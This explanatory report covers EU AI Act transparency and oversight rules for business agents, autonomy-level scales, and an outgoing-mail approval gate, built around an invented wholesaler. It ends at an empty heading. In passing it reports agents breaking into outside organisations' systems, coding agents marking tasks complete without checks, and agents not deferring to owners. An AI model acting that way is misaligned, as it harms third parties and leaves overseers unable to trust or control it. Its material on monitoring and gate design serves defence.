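# AI labelling and human oversight of autonomous business agents with graded autonomy levels

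## Business agents and the rules that apply to them

A business agent is an AI system that plans steps and uses tools to act on a company's data and accounts, including its mail, customer records and payments. Companies give agents clerical work such as answering customers, chasing unpaid invoices and keeping addresses up to date. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Ordinary software gives the model information, carries out the actions specified in its output, and returns the results so that the model can produce the next step.

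If a customer asks where a parcel is, a plain chatbot writes an answer and changes nothing outside the conversation. An agent can look up the order, find that the carrier has lost the parcel, book a replacement, write to the customer and add a note to the file. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that set agents apart. An agent breaks a goal into ordered sub-tasks, calls outside tools such as databases or mail programs, and carries out intermediate steps without a person's approval for each one. It also changes things outside itself, for instance by sending a message or editing a record, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The line between chatbots and agents is not sharp, and a customer-service chatbot that can issue a refund is an agent in this sense even if the company calls it a chatbot.

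The example from here on is an invented but ordinary company, "the wholesaler". It sells catering equipment in the EU to restaurants, hotels and some sole traders, and has 180 staff and a yearly turnover of €40 million. Its own developers built an agent on a language model rented from an AI company. The agent has three jobs.

| Job | Data the agent reads | Tools, and what they change | People it affects |
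|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Incoming mail, earlier correspondence, order history, product information | Mail account (sends replies); ticket system (opens cases, passes them to staff) | Customers, suppliers, anyone else who writes in |
| Customer records | Names, contact details, orders, payment history, staff notes | Customer database (corrects addresses, merges duplicates, adds notes) | Contact persons at customer firms, sole traders, the sales staff who rely on the records |
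| Invoices | Supplier invoices, purchase orders, unpaid balances, bank statements | Accounting software (matches invoices to orders, prepares payments); mail account (sends reminders) | Customers who owe money, suppliers waiting for it, accounts staff |

Nannini and colleagues think compliance should start with an inventory of this kind. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They give little weight to its internal construction, since most agents share the same basic pattern. The wholesaler's three jobs are fairly harmless by these criteria. But a small extension, such as having the agent judge whether a sole trader is creditworthy, would move it into the category that the EU regulates most strictly short of a ban.

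A common design for controlling such an agent has three parts. Each task gets an autonomy level, which sets what the agent may do without a person's decision, from only making suggestions at the lowest levels to acting without review at the highest. An external-communication gate holds any message or document addressed outside the company until a rule or a person releases it. The person who releases, edits or rejects what the gate holds is the approver. Everything the agent sends also carries a label, a visible sign that an AI system generated it. At the wholesaler, the agent might correct a postcode on its own, send a routine order confirmation because a rule allows it, and leave a payment reminder at the gate until someone in accounts has read it. All its mail would carry the same label.

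The design addresses regulators' demands for transparency and human oversight, which are easy to confuse. Transparency means that people know an AI system is involved. Human oversight means that people can, in practice, understand, correct, override and stop the system. Labels support transparency, while the levels and the gate support oversight, and a company can have either without the other. For example, the wholesaler could send a labelled reminder that nobody there had read, or have an approver check a reminder line by line but not tell the customer that a machine drafted it.

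The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act apply to ordinary systems that converse with people or generate content, while the oversight duty in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. For the three jobs in the table, the wholesaler must therefore be transparent with people under the Act, but the gate is largely its own choice unless another law, such as data-protection law, requires human involvement.

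### How the AI Act covers agents

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the EU bans. The second covers high-risk systems, whose intended purpose falls in a category the act regulates strictly, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The third covers limited-risk systems, which are subject to transparency duties, and the fourth covers everything else.

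"Agent" is not a legal term in this scheme. Nannini and colleagues say the legislature omitted it deliberately, defining AI systems by function so that it would not have to rewrite the law each time the technology changed. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues compare agents with each element of this definition and find that they meet all of them. The clause on autonomy covers agents that need confirmation for every action as well as those that need none, and the clause on influencing environments covers the wholesaler's agent editing a customer record.

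In its FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission reaches the same conclusion. It says that agents are "not a separate category of AI" and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, so the existing rules apply. The Commission names in particular the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, the transparency duties, and the high-risk requirements where an agent qualifies. It also describes its thinking on regulating agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Nannini and colleagues quoted that phrase in April 2026, and it still appears in a version of the page that mentions a code of practice from June. The AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the act, is seeking contractors to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

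Two texts from July 2026 go a little further. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 include a paragraph on agents and mention agents that manage correspondence or conclude contracts. In the same month, the EU amended the AI Act and added the term "Agentic AI" to its annexes, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The entry creates no duty for anyone who runs an agent.

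There is disagreement over whether the lack of a separate category matters. Nannini and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that the act assumes distinct products with stable risks and fixed roles, and that systems which adapt and delegate work to one another fit all three assumptions poorly. They also cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the technical standards for the act would probably not fully address the risks from agents. These objections are strongest for high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts over time. The law still covers the wholesaler's agent, but the wholesaler lacks detailed instructions on how to apply general rules to a system that acts in many small steps.

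### Provider and deployer

The AI Act divides its duties between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, and to add machine-readable marking to the output. It requires deployers to tell people about certain uses and label certain published content.

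The wholesaler is both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), or transparency guidelines, classify an organisation as a provider if it develops an interactive system in-house and puts it into service for its own use under its own name, even if it doesn't sell the system. This is almost exactly the wholesaler's case. The wholesaler is also the deployer because it decides what to use the agent for, and the Commission states that one company can hold both roles for the same system. The wholesaler's employees hold neither role because they act under the company's instructions, so the approver in accounts does not become a deployer by releasing a reminder.

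Using another company's language model does not shift these duties to that company. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on someone else's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, which may have different providers with different obligations. Article 50 applies to the system. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission only encourages model makers to build in measures that help their customers comply.

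If the wholesaler had bought a finished agent and used it without modification, the vendor would be the provider and the wholesaler only a deployer. The Commission also gives the example of a company that modifies a bought system, for instance with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of a new system. Many firms will fall between these two cases because they buy an agent platform, write their own instructions for it, connect it to their own database and give it the company's name. The examples do not settle how much of this makes a firm a provider, so such a firm would do well to agree with its vendor in writing who handles disclosure and marking. The contract cannot change who the law regards as the provider, but it can ensure that someone does the work.

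The guidelines are themselves non-binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the act.

### The timetable

The dates changed in July 2026, which makes many older summaries wrong. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties. In its preamble the legislature blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The dates that matter for business agents are now these:

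| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The transparency duties of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU product law |

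The August 2026 date has no general exemption for older systems, so the wholesaler's agent had to disclose that it was an AI from 2 August 2026 even if it had been answering mail since 2025. Only the marking duty was delayed, to 2 December, and the official texts differ on which older systems qualify. The amended Article 111(4) covers systems "placed on the market" before August, while the Commission's transparency guidelines also include those put into service. An agent that a company builds for its own use is never placed on the market, so the wholesaler had to mark its agent's output from August under the regulation's wording, but from December under the Commission's reading. The regulation is the binding text. The difference now matters only for those four months, because the marking duty has applied under either reading since 2 December 2026.

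The rule on older systems is much more lenient for high-risk systems. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

### Fines and enforcement

A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is the lower of the two. This is always the percentage, because 3% of turnover is less than €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The wholesaler is in this group and has a turnover of €40 million, so its maximum fine is €1.2 million. The July amendment extended the lower ceiling to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the small-firm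 definition. A larger group with a turnover of €400 million still faces the €15 million ceiling, even though 3% of its turnover is €12 million. When setting a fine within these limits, authorities must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional, and how far the company cooperated.

The authority that would act depends on who made the model. Under the amended act, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. The wholesaler rents its model from an unrelated company, so it answers to the market surveillance authority of its own country. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. By 17 June, the website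 artificialintelligenceact.eu listed nine countries that had designated both required authorities, twelve that had partly done so and six that had designated neither.

The AI Office and national authorities together formally began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Known enforcement activity since then has concerned the makers of large models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*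 (2026), treats this as a test of whether the act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question that has little bearing on a business agent sending a labelled payment reminder.

The news has reported no fine or case under Article 50 up to early December 2026, though national authorities may have opened cases that the press has not covered. A case can start with a complaint to the authority from anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach, including a customer of the wholesaler who discovers that an agent, not a person, was answering from the shared mailbox.

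## How autonomy levels are defined, assigned and changed

No standard scale of autonomy levels exists, so a company grading its agent's tasks must choose among several scales or write its own. Sheridan and Verplank graded automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles in 1978, and the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars later became a model for AI scales. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts today's scales by what they measure: how much of a task the AI can do unaided, which role it plays towards the person, or which role it leaves to the person. Scales written for companies also grade agents by which actions they may take and how well the company can prove that it controls them.

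The same autonomy level number can mean different things on different scales. "Level 4" can mean that a person still approves important steps, or that the agent runs high-impact processes by itself. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how the level is defined.

### What the main scales measure

The best-known scale for AI agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), grades them by the role left to the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and agency as a separate property that depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator but works all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

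| Level | User's role | How the work runs | Control the agent must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user invokes the agent or approves its actions |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take over | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
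| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues see an agent's autonomy level as a design decision. Developers can keep a very capable agent at L1 by making it ask before every action, and a weak agent can work at L5 if its task is narrow and simple.

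At L4, unless the user has fixed the conditions in advance, the agent must work out for itself which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question. The test agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but did not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The study places them at L2 on Mirsky's six-level scale, on which an agent reaches L3 only if it notices its own limits and hands over in time. A company that wants certain actions to require approval should therefore write the conditions into ordinary software and not leave them to the model's judgement.

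A second type of scale grades by permitted action. deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, sets out five levels for companies:

- L0, observe: the agent retrieves, summarises or classifies, and changes nothing.
- L1, draft: it writes recommendations or drafts, and a person carries them out.
- L2, prepare: it sets up an action completely, and a person approves the submission.
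- L3, bounded execute: it carries out reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget.
- L4, high-autonomy execute: it runs high-impact workflows, but only if the company has explicitly accepted the risk, monitors the agent continuously and can roll back its actions.

This scale is easier to check than the first because most of its levels correspond to tool permissions. An agent at L0 needs no write access, and an administrator can confirm in a few minutes that it has none. deVadoss tested the wider architecture on 10,000 simulated tasks, using a formula for the probability of success. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence that companies using these levels have fewer accidents.

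*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) ties its five readiness levels to the evidence a company can provide. An experimental agent (level 0) runs in a sandbox, an assisted agent (level 1) only retrieves and summarises, and a supervised agent (level 2) prepares actions for approval. Controlled (level 3) and assured (level 4) agents both act on their own and differ mainly in what the company can demonstrate. At level 4, the company enforces its policies while the agent runs, monitors the agent continuously, and can replay a decision to check why the system allowed or stopped it.

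Sure illustrates this with an invented finance agent that receives a request to pay a registered vendor $75,000. Company policy requires a second approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold the instruction and record which condition failed, because a log written after the money had left would show what happened without preventing it. When someone adds the approval and replays the request, the system should let the payment through.

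The fourth approach, from staff at ExxonMobil, uses two scales. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grades what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. Zheng and colleagues compare agents to employees, who may be able to do something and still need a signature. At A1 the agent performs single tasks on request, and at A2 it only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo its actions or another safeguard. At A4 people set goals and constraints but no longer watch the steps, and at A5 they set only policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

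### The wholesaler's tasks on two scales

The table applies the first two scales to four tasks. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which fits an office assistant better than an agent that starts work when an email arrives. The table therefore treats the responsible employee as the user. The euro limits are examples.

| Task and arrangement | By user's role (Feng and colleagues) | By permitted action (deVadoss) |
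|---|---|---|
| Summarise an account when a salesperson asks | L1, operator | L0, observe |
| Summarise every account overnight, with nobody involved | L5, observer | L0, observe |
| Draft a reply that an employee edits and sends | L2, collaborator | L1, draft |
| Send a reminder after someone in accounts approves it | L4, approver | L2, prepare |
| Send first reminders under €500 by rule; ask about the rest | L4, approver | L3, bounded execute |
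| Issue a refund after someone in accounts approves it | L4, approver | L2, prepare |
| Issue refunds up to €50 alone; ask about the rest | L4, approver | L3, bounded execute |

The two scales differ most on the overnight summaries. One puts them at the top because no person takes part, and the other puts them at the bottom, L0, because the agent changes nothing outside itself. Both gradings are reasonable, but L0 does not mean that errors are harmless, since a salesperson may rely on a wrong summary the next morning.

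The two scales also classify reminders differently. Feng and colleagues' L4 covers both reminders that a person has read before they go out and reminders that a rule releases, as long as the agent asks about the important ones. deVadoss puts these two kinds at different levels. deVadoss's scale of permitted actions is therefore more useful to a company that wants to know whether anyone reads a message before the customer does.

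Neither scale distinguishes sending a reminder from issuing a refund, although a mistaken reminder may lose the company some goodwill and a mistaken refund loses it money. A level describes how much freedom an agent has in a task, so the company has to decide separately how much it should have.

### Assigning a level

Zheng and colleagues assign autonomy levels in two steps. First they assess the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on its level. A C3 agent, for example, can have at most A3. Then they ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the action, who is accountable and which safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application before using it.

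The paper describes two systems in use at ExxonMobil, each held one level below its limit. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but it runs under supervision (A3) because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out analyses with its tools (C3), but the company allows it only to advise (A2). Engineers can check a repaired dataset against a reliable source and undo the repair. The advice is harder to check because it often depends on judgement, and installing wrongly sized equipment in a well is hard to undo. The two cases show the company's reasoning, but not that the chosen levels prevented errors. The paper leaves a wider evaluation to future work.

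There are two ways to measure the upper limit. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and calculates the share an agent completes in each group. The wholesaler could do this with old mail, and might find that its agent handles nearly all parcel enquiries but only half of the disputes that involve several invoices. Feng and colleagues object that such a score measures capability alone. They propose letting the agent try without help, then adding approvals, then consultation and so on until it passes a chosen accuracy threshold. This identifies the least human involvement the agent needs to pass. It may take up to five rounds of testing, but it shows the company how much staff time the agent will need.

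The risk step depends on the task. deVadoss bases the level on the action's risk and reversibility, and on the available confidence and evidence. deVadoss's possible triggers for human approval include legal, financial and customer impact. Four criteria cover most of the wholesaler's decisions.

**Reversibility.** Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the customer has since read. The agent can restore an old postcode from the log, but a wrong postcode is easy to correct only until the delivery van leaves. Merging two customer records is reversible only if the software keeps both originals.

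The wholesaler needs a limit on the agent's daily total as well as a limit per action. Otherwise, an agent that may refund €50 without asking could pay out €10,000 in a day by making 200 refunds.

**Data sensitivity.** An account summary on a salesperson's screen carries less risk than the same summary attached to an email. An agent's autonomy level should depend on both what data it reads and where that data goes.

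The harm a mistake does depends partly on who is affected. A hotel chain's accounts department will query a mistaken reminder and forget it, but a sole trader in financial trouble may take it much harder. Sure similarly requires stronger evidence for an agent that can initiate refunds than for one that summarises public FAQs.

deVadoss and Zheng and colleagues list criteria without giving them weights. An average would be a poor way to combine them, since a task that is cheap, harmless to privacy and impossible to reverse would come out as moderately safe. It is more prudent to let the worst criterion decide. On that basis the wholesaler might put summaries at deVadoss's L0, postcode corrections and small refunds at L3, and reminders, larger refunds and unusual replies at L2.

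A level also needs enforcement. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction in the prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave, only makes a forbidden action less likely, whereas removing the tool prevents it. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a proposed system for mines in which operators set one of three levels (suggestion, approval or automatic) for each type of situation and each agent. Irreversible actions go to a human dispatcher. The full design includes an independent layer of safety rules, but the prototype does not, so only the operators' settings guarantee this handover in the prototype, and one wrong setting could remove the safeguard.

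### Promotion and demotion on evidence

A first assignment is partly a guess, and many designs let the agent earn more freedom. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an exact rule. Their agent has a separate level for each skill, from observing, through drafts that a supervisor checks and outputs that a person approves, to independent work. The measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a fixed batch that a person had to correct. To move up, a skill must pass these tests:

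1. The correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
2. It is at or below a fixed threshold.
3. If the company has a validated automatic quality score, enough of the outputs reach the required mark.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose that accounts staff correct 12, 9, 6 and then 4 of every 100 reminders, and that the threshold is 5%. The latest rate is below both the first rate and the threshold, so the manager may promote the skill. The system demotes a skill without the manager's approval when the correction rate rises above a second threshold or when the inputs become too unlike those the agent has handled before. Requiring approval only for promotion makes sense, since a wrong promotion can lose the business customers, which is worse than the extra staff time a wrong demotion takes.

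One weakness of the rule is that its first test, read literally, excludes a skill that the agent has performed well from the start. If the correction rate holds steady at 2%, it never improves, so the skill never qualifies. A company could instead require that the rate has not risen.

Rare errors are also hard to detect in small batches. Even if staff correct none of 100 reminders, the true error rate could be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 15 out of 500 reminders a month would be wrong.

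A more serious problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped reading carefully. They recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and occasionally inserting test cases. After promotion, nobody approves each reminder, so the correction rate counts only the errors that someone happens to notice. The wholesaler would therefore have to keep checking a random sample. Weber and Taneja's pilot tested methods for improving output quality, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge. It did not test whether the promotion rule selects reliable agents.

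There is more practical experience in network operations. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system at Microsoft Azure with levels from 0, where the agent only advises, to 4, where it can refine its own procedures. To be promoted, it must stay above set thresholds for a minimum period on five measures:

- the share of incidents it resolves correctly without help
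- the time it takes
- how often it acts wrongly or needlessly
- how often the system reverses its actions
- how often people override it

Too many failures in one category of incident lower the agent's level for that category, while a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories by itself and acts needlessly in under 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers.

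These are a company's results for its own system, and Malik gives percentages without the number of incidents behind them. The setting was also favourable, because software can check whether a network device works after a repair, and the system can restore the previous configuration. The wholesaler has some tasks like this, such as matching an invoice to an order. But no automatic test reliably shows whether a reply to an angry customer was good, and the wholesaler cannot take the reply back.

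An agent's own report of success is weak evidence for promotion. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 work sessions of AI coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no such check between the edit and the mark. The sessions came from one developer and one product, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Khan and K S propose evidence requirements for each level and class of task, and automatic demotion if performance drops, for example after a model upgrade. The wholesaler, which rents its model, should therefore retest its agent whenever the AI company changes the model version.

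An agent's autonomy level should sometimes fall even when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that permission should last only while the evidence behind it still applies. For example, if a trading agent was tested in normal markets, those tests provide little evidence of how it will behave in a severe disruption. The system should then reduce the agent's limits, require approval or let it only recommend. A more ordinary case at the wholesaler would be a bank feed that has sent no data to the accounting software since Friday. Some customers who appear to owe money have already paid, so the agent should stop sending reminders until the feed works again.

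Shajari also covers actions that are already queued when an agent's authority changes. The system gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. If it approved an order under version 41 and the limits shrink before the order goes out, it must reject the order and assess it again under version 42. Without this check, the wholesaler could demote its agent at noon and still send 60 reminders that a rule had released that morning. Shajari tested the mechanism with a simulated broker. The test shows that the mechanism can work in software, but not how often it would prevent harm.

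Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an independent body tests an agent and states the highest level at which it may run. New tools or a new environment can invalidate the certificate, because either can change when the agent asks for help. Even without a certificate, the wholesaler can review the level whenever it connects the agent to another system. Moving a task to a higher level can also change its legal position where a law requires human involvement.

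### The levels at which enterprise agents run

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic information on products. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and grades them on Feng and colleagues' scale. It classes 13 as enterprise platforms, on which companies build agents for their own workflows, 12 as chat applications, and five as agents that operate a browser or a device.

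Staufer and colleagues found a gap in autonomy between design and deployment on enterprise platforms. While building an agent, a person chooses the triggers, actions and safeguards, and eight of the 13 platforms offer AI help at L1 or L2. Once deployed, the agents often run at L3 to L5. An event such as a new email starts them, and they work without human involvement. They name six platforms where this happens: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

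HubSpot Breeze, an agent builder attached to a customer database, shows how the gap arises. Its agents are at L1 to L3 during design and at L5 when changes in the data start them automatically. Their actions need approval unless the agent's creator decides otherwise, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without approval. A manager who watched the design phase could easily overestimate how much supervision follows. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a running agent for four of the 30 agents they studied, including Breeze, watsonx and n8n, although these act autonomously. An off switch is the only control that Feng and colleagues' scale still requires at L5.

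These findings describe what the platforms make possible, which may differ from how most customers use them. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, ran no experiments, and graded the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The Index also excludes agents that companies build for internal use, such as the wholesaler's, and it is now almost a year old. The findings still give a company buying a platform good reason to check what happens after deployment, when an event rather than an employee starts the agent.

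### Where a single level misleads

Staufer and colleagues also found that the level can vary widely within one product. An ordinary chat may run at L1, while a "deep research" function runs at L3 to L5. A single grade for the whole product would hide this variation, as would a single grade for the wholesaler's agent. If the company called the agent "L3" because it corrects postcodes by itself, a reader might conclude that it also sends payments without approval. If the company instead graded the agent by its riskiest task, staff would have to approve every postcode correction.

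Grading each task separately solves part of the problem, and Weber and Taneja, Malik, and Khan and K S all do something similar. But even a single task has several dimensions. Shajari treats authority as a set of limits on actions, amounts, resources, approvals and the like, and counts one set as stricter than another only if it is no more permissive in any of them. Many sets therefore can't be ranked against each other. For example, one agent may refund €50 to anyone, while another may refund €500 but only to long-standing hotel customers. Each is stricter in one respect, so no single number can express the difference. A company can still use levels as a summary if it records the actual limits beside them.

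Separate grades do not help when the harm comes from a sequence. Kaptein and colleagues give a simple case: reading a database is harmless, but reading it and then sending an email outside the company may leak data. No inspection of either step alone would reveal this. The same can happen across the wholesaler's three jobs:

1. A fraudster posing as a restaurant writes to the shared mailbox and asks the company to update the restaurant's email address.
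2. The agent changes the address in the customer database. It may do this alone, since the change is reversible and involves no money.
3. A week later it sends a routine reminder, with a list of unpaid invoices, to the address on file.

Every step is within its level, but the fraudster now has the restaurant's financial details. Having a person approve the reminder might not help, because they would see a correct text, a correct amount and the address from the database. Kaptein and colleagues note that the path leading to an approval may already contain the violation.

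Small steps can also add up to a decision that nobody knowingly made. The agent might misclassify a sole trader's complaint about a broken oven as a payment dispute and add a note to the customer record. A salesperson might later read the note and refuse the trader credit. On deVadoss's scale, the agent only classified a message and made a minor, reversible edit.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest checking each proposed action against everything that came before it. Their rules consider which agent is acting, the steps so far, the next step and the state of the organisation, and return a probability that the action would break a policy. The wholesaler could require, for example, that a person confirm the recipient by telephone if the address has changed in the past 30 days. The reminder would then move from L3 to L2 because of its history, even though its content is routine. Such rules detect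 only the sequences that someone has thought of, and the paper presents a concept without experimental results.

A complementary method looks for dangerous combinations of permissions before the agent runs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) starts from least privilege, the security principle that a user should have only the permissions a task requires, and argues that agents can combine permissions that look harmless individually. The method represents the company's systems as a tree. The distance between two actions is 2^−(2D+1) multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both actions. If the smallest unit containing both the wholesaler's sales and finance departments is the whole company (D = 0), the distance between actions in the two departments is 1/2 before the sensitivity factor is applied. For actions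 in two different systems within one department (D = 1), it is 1/8.

Parisel then connects two agents if they can exchange messages or one can write something the other reads, provided the distance between their actions reaches a threshold the company has set. An agent's effective autonomy includes the actions of every agent it can influence in this way. The wholesaler's records job writes the addresses that its invoice job reads, and their data lies in different departments. If the wholesaler treats its three jobs as separate agents, the records job could therefore count as influencing financial mail, although it has no permission to send any. The method is deliberately cautious. It counts possible influence even if none has ever occurred, and a low threshold will connect almost everything.

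Zheng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and grade their data-repair system as a whole, because its component agents each rate C3 but the full system rates C4. They also keep the number of levels small so that legal and risk staff can apply them consistently. For the same reason, a company can add only a limited number of special rules. A workable compromise for the wholesaler is to assign a level to each task, add a few rules for known dangerous sequences, and review the whole chain whenever one job starts to use data that another job writes.

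## How a gate on external communication works

The external-communication gate enforces autonomy levels for outgoing mail. The agent has no direct access to the mail server. It can only submit a proposed message, which the gate releases, holds for a person or blocks.

### From proposal to sent message

Suppose a restaurant owes the wholesaler €1,240 and the invoice is 20 days overdue. The agent drafts a reminder and attaches the invoice. At this point the model has only produced a request to use the mail tool, with the recipient, text and attachments in separate fields. The gate receives the request and checks each field.

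| Check | What the gate compares | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Every address, including hidden copies, with the customer record | Hold if the address changed in the past 30 days |
| Content | Amounts, prices and dates with the accounting software; wording that suggests a promise or legal threat | Hold if an amount differs or the text offers a discount |
| Attachments | The customer number on each file with the recipient's | Block another customer's invoice |
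| Data class | How sensitive the data in the message is: public, customer-specific or internal | Block staff notes |

Microsoft gives an example of the first check in its developer documentation for Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents. An agent looks up a customer's address and enters it correctly, but its request also contains an unknown address in the blind-copy field. The checking service blocks the request and returns a code and a sentence naming the faulty field.

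A list of permitted addresses or domains catches mail to strangers, but it misses "a correct domain on the wrong person", as Nylas' *Restrict AI agent email recipients* points out. The wholesaler's reminder might go to a hotel's head chef instead of its accounts department. Nylas, which sells email software for agents, recommends a dry run before launch, in which the agent writes complete messages and staff check the intended recipients, but nothing leaves the company.

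A message's content is the hardest part to check. Software can compare an amount with a database, but recognising a promise requires a keyword list or a second language model, and both make mistakes. If the result is uncertain, the gate should hold the message.

A rule then combines the results. The wholesaler lets only first reminders under €500 go out automatically, so the gate holds this one. Sure includes another outcome, narrowing, in which the system permits only part of an action. For example, the gate could send the reminder without the attached list of the customer's other orders. The gate blocks messages that no approver should be able to release.

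The approver can edit the held message, release it or reject it. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* describes a review screen that shows the steps the agent took, marks the fields the agent filled in, and gives a reason for each value, such as "based on vendor history". An orange icon marks values the agent is less certain about. For a reminder, the approver most needs to see the current balance and the customer's latest messages beside the draft, because a wrong balance is hard to notice in a well-written email.

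After approval, the software should lock the text, recipients and attachments, and send exactly those. It can do this by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the message changes, and checking it again just before sending. Without a lock, an attachment may no longer match what the approver read. In Microsoft's Sales Order Agent, for example, a reviewer may change a quote while the email containing it is waiting. Microsoft says the reviewer can discard the email and have the agent write a new one with the updated attachment. The reviewer can also keep the original email, but this option is meant for unchanged quotes, and choosing it by mistake could send the old version. The wholesaler's gate should also check the balance again before sending, since the restaurant may have paid after the approval.

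Finally, the gate records what happened. Sure's version of this record is a receipt containing the identity and authority behind the action, the policy, the evidence, the tool, the outcome, the time, and a hash or an identifier for replaying the decision. The wholesaler's receipt should also include the original draft, the final text and the approver's name. The wholesaler can then compare the two texts to calculate the correction rate for promotion decisions. Evidence of human review can also matter when a company decides whether a text needs a label.

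*When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) proposes a shorter log with five fields: who acted, what went in, what action followed, what the result was, and the value at which a person must decide. Vonk adds that a system is documented but not controlled if nobody reads its log. Some products may not provide such a log. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in only ten of the 30 agents they studied, and for many enterprise agents they could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

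### Why the check sits outside the model

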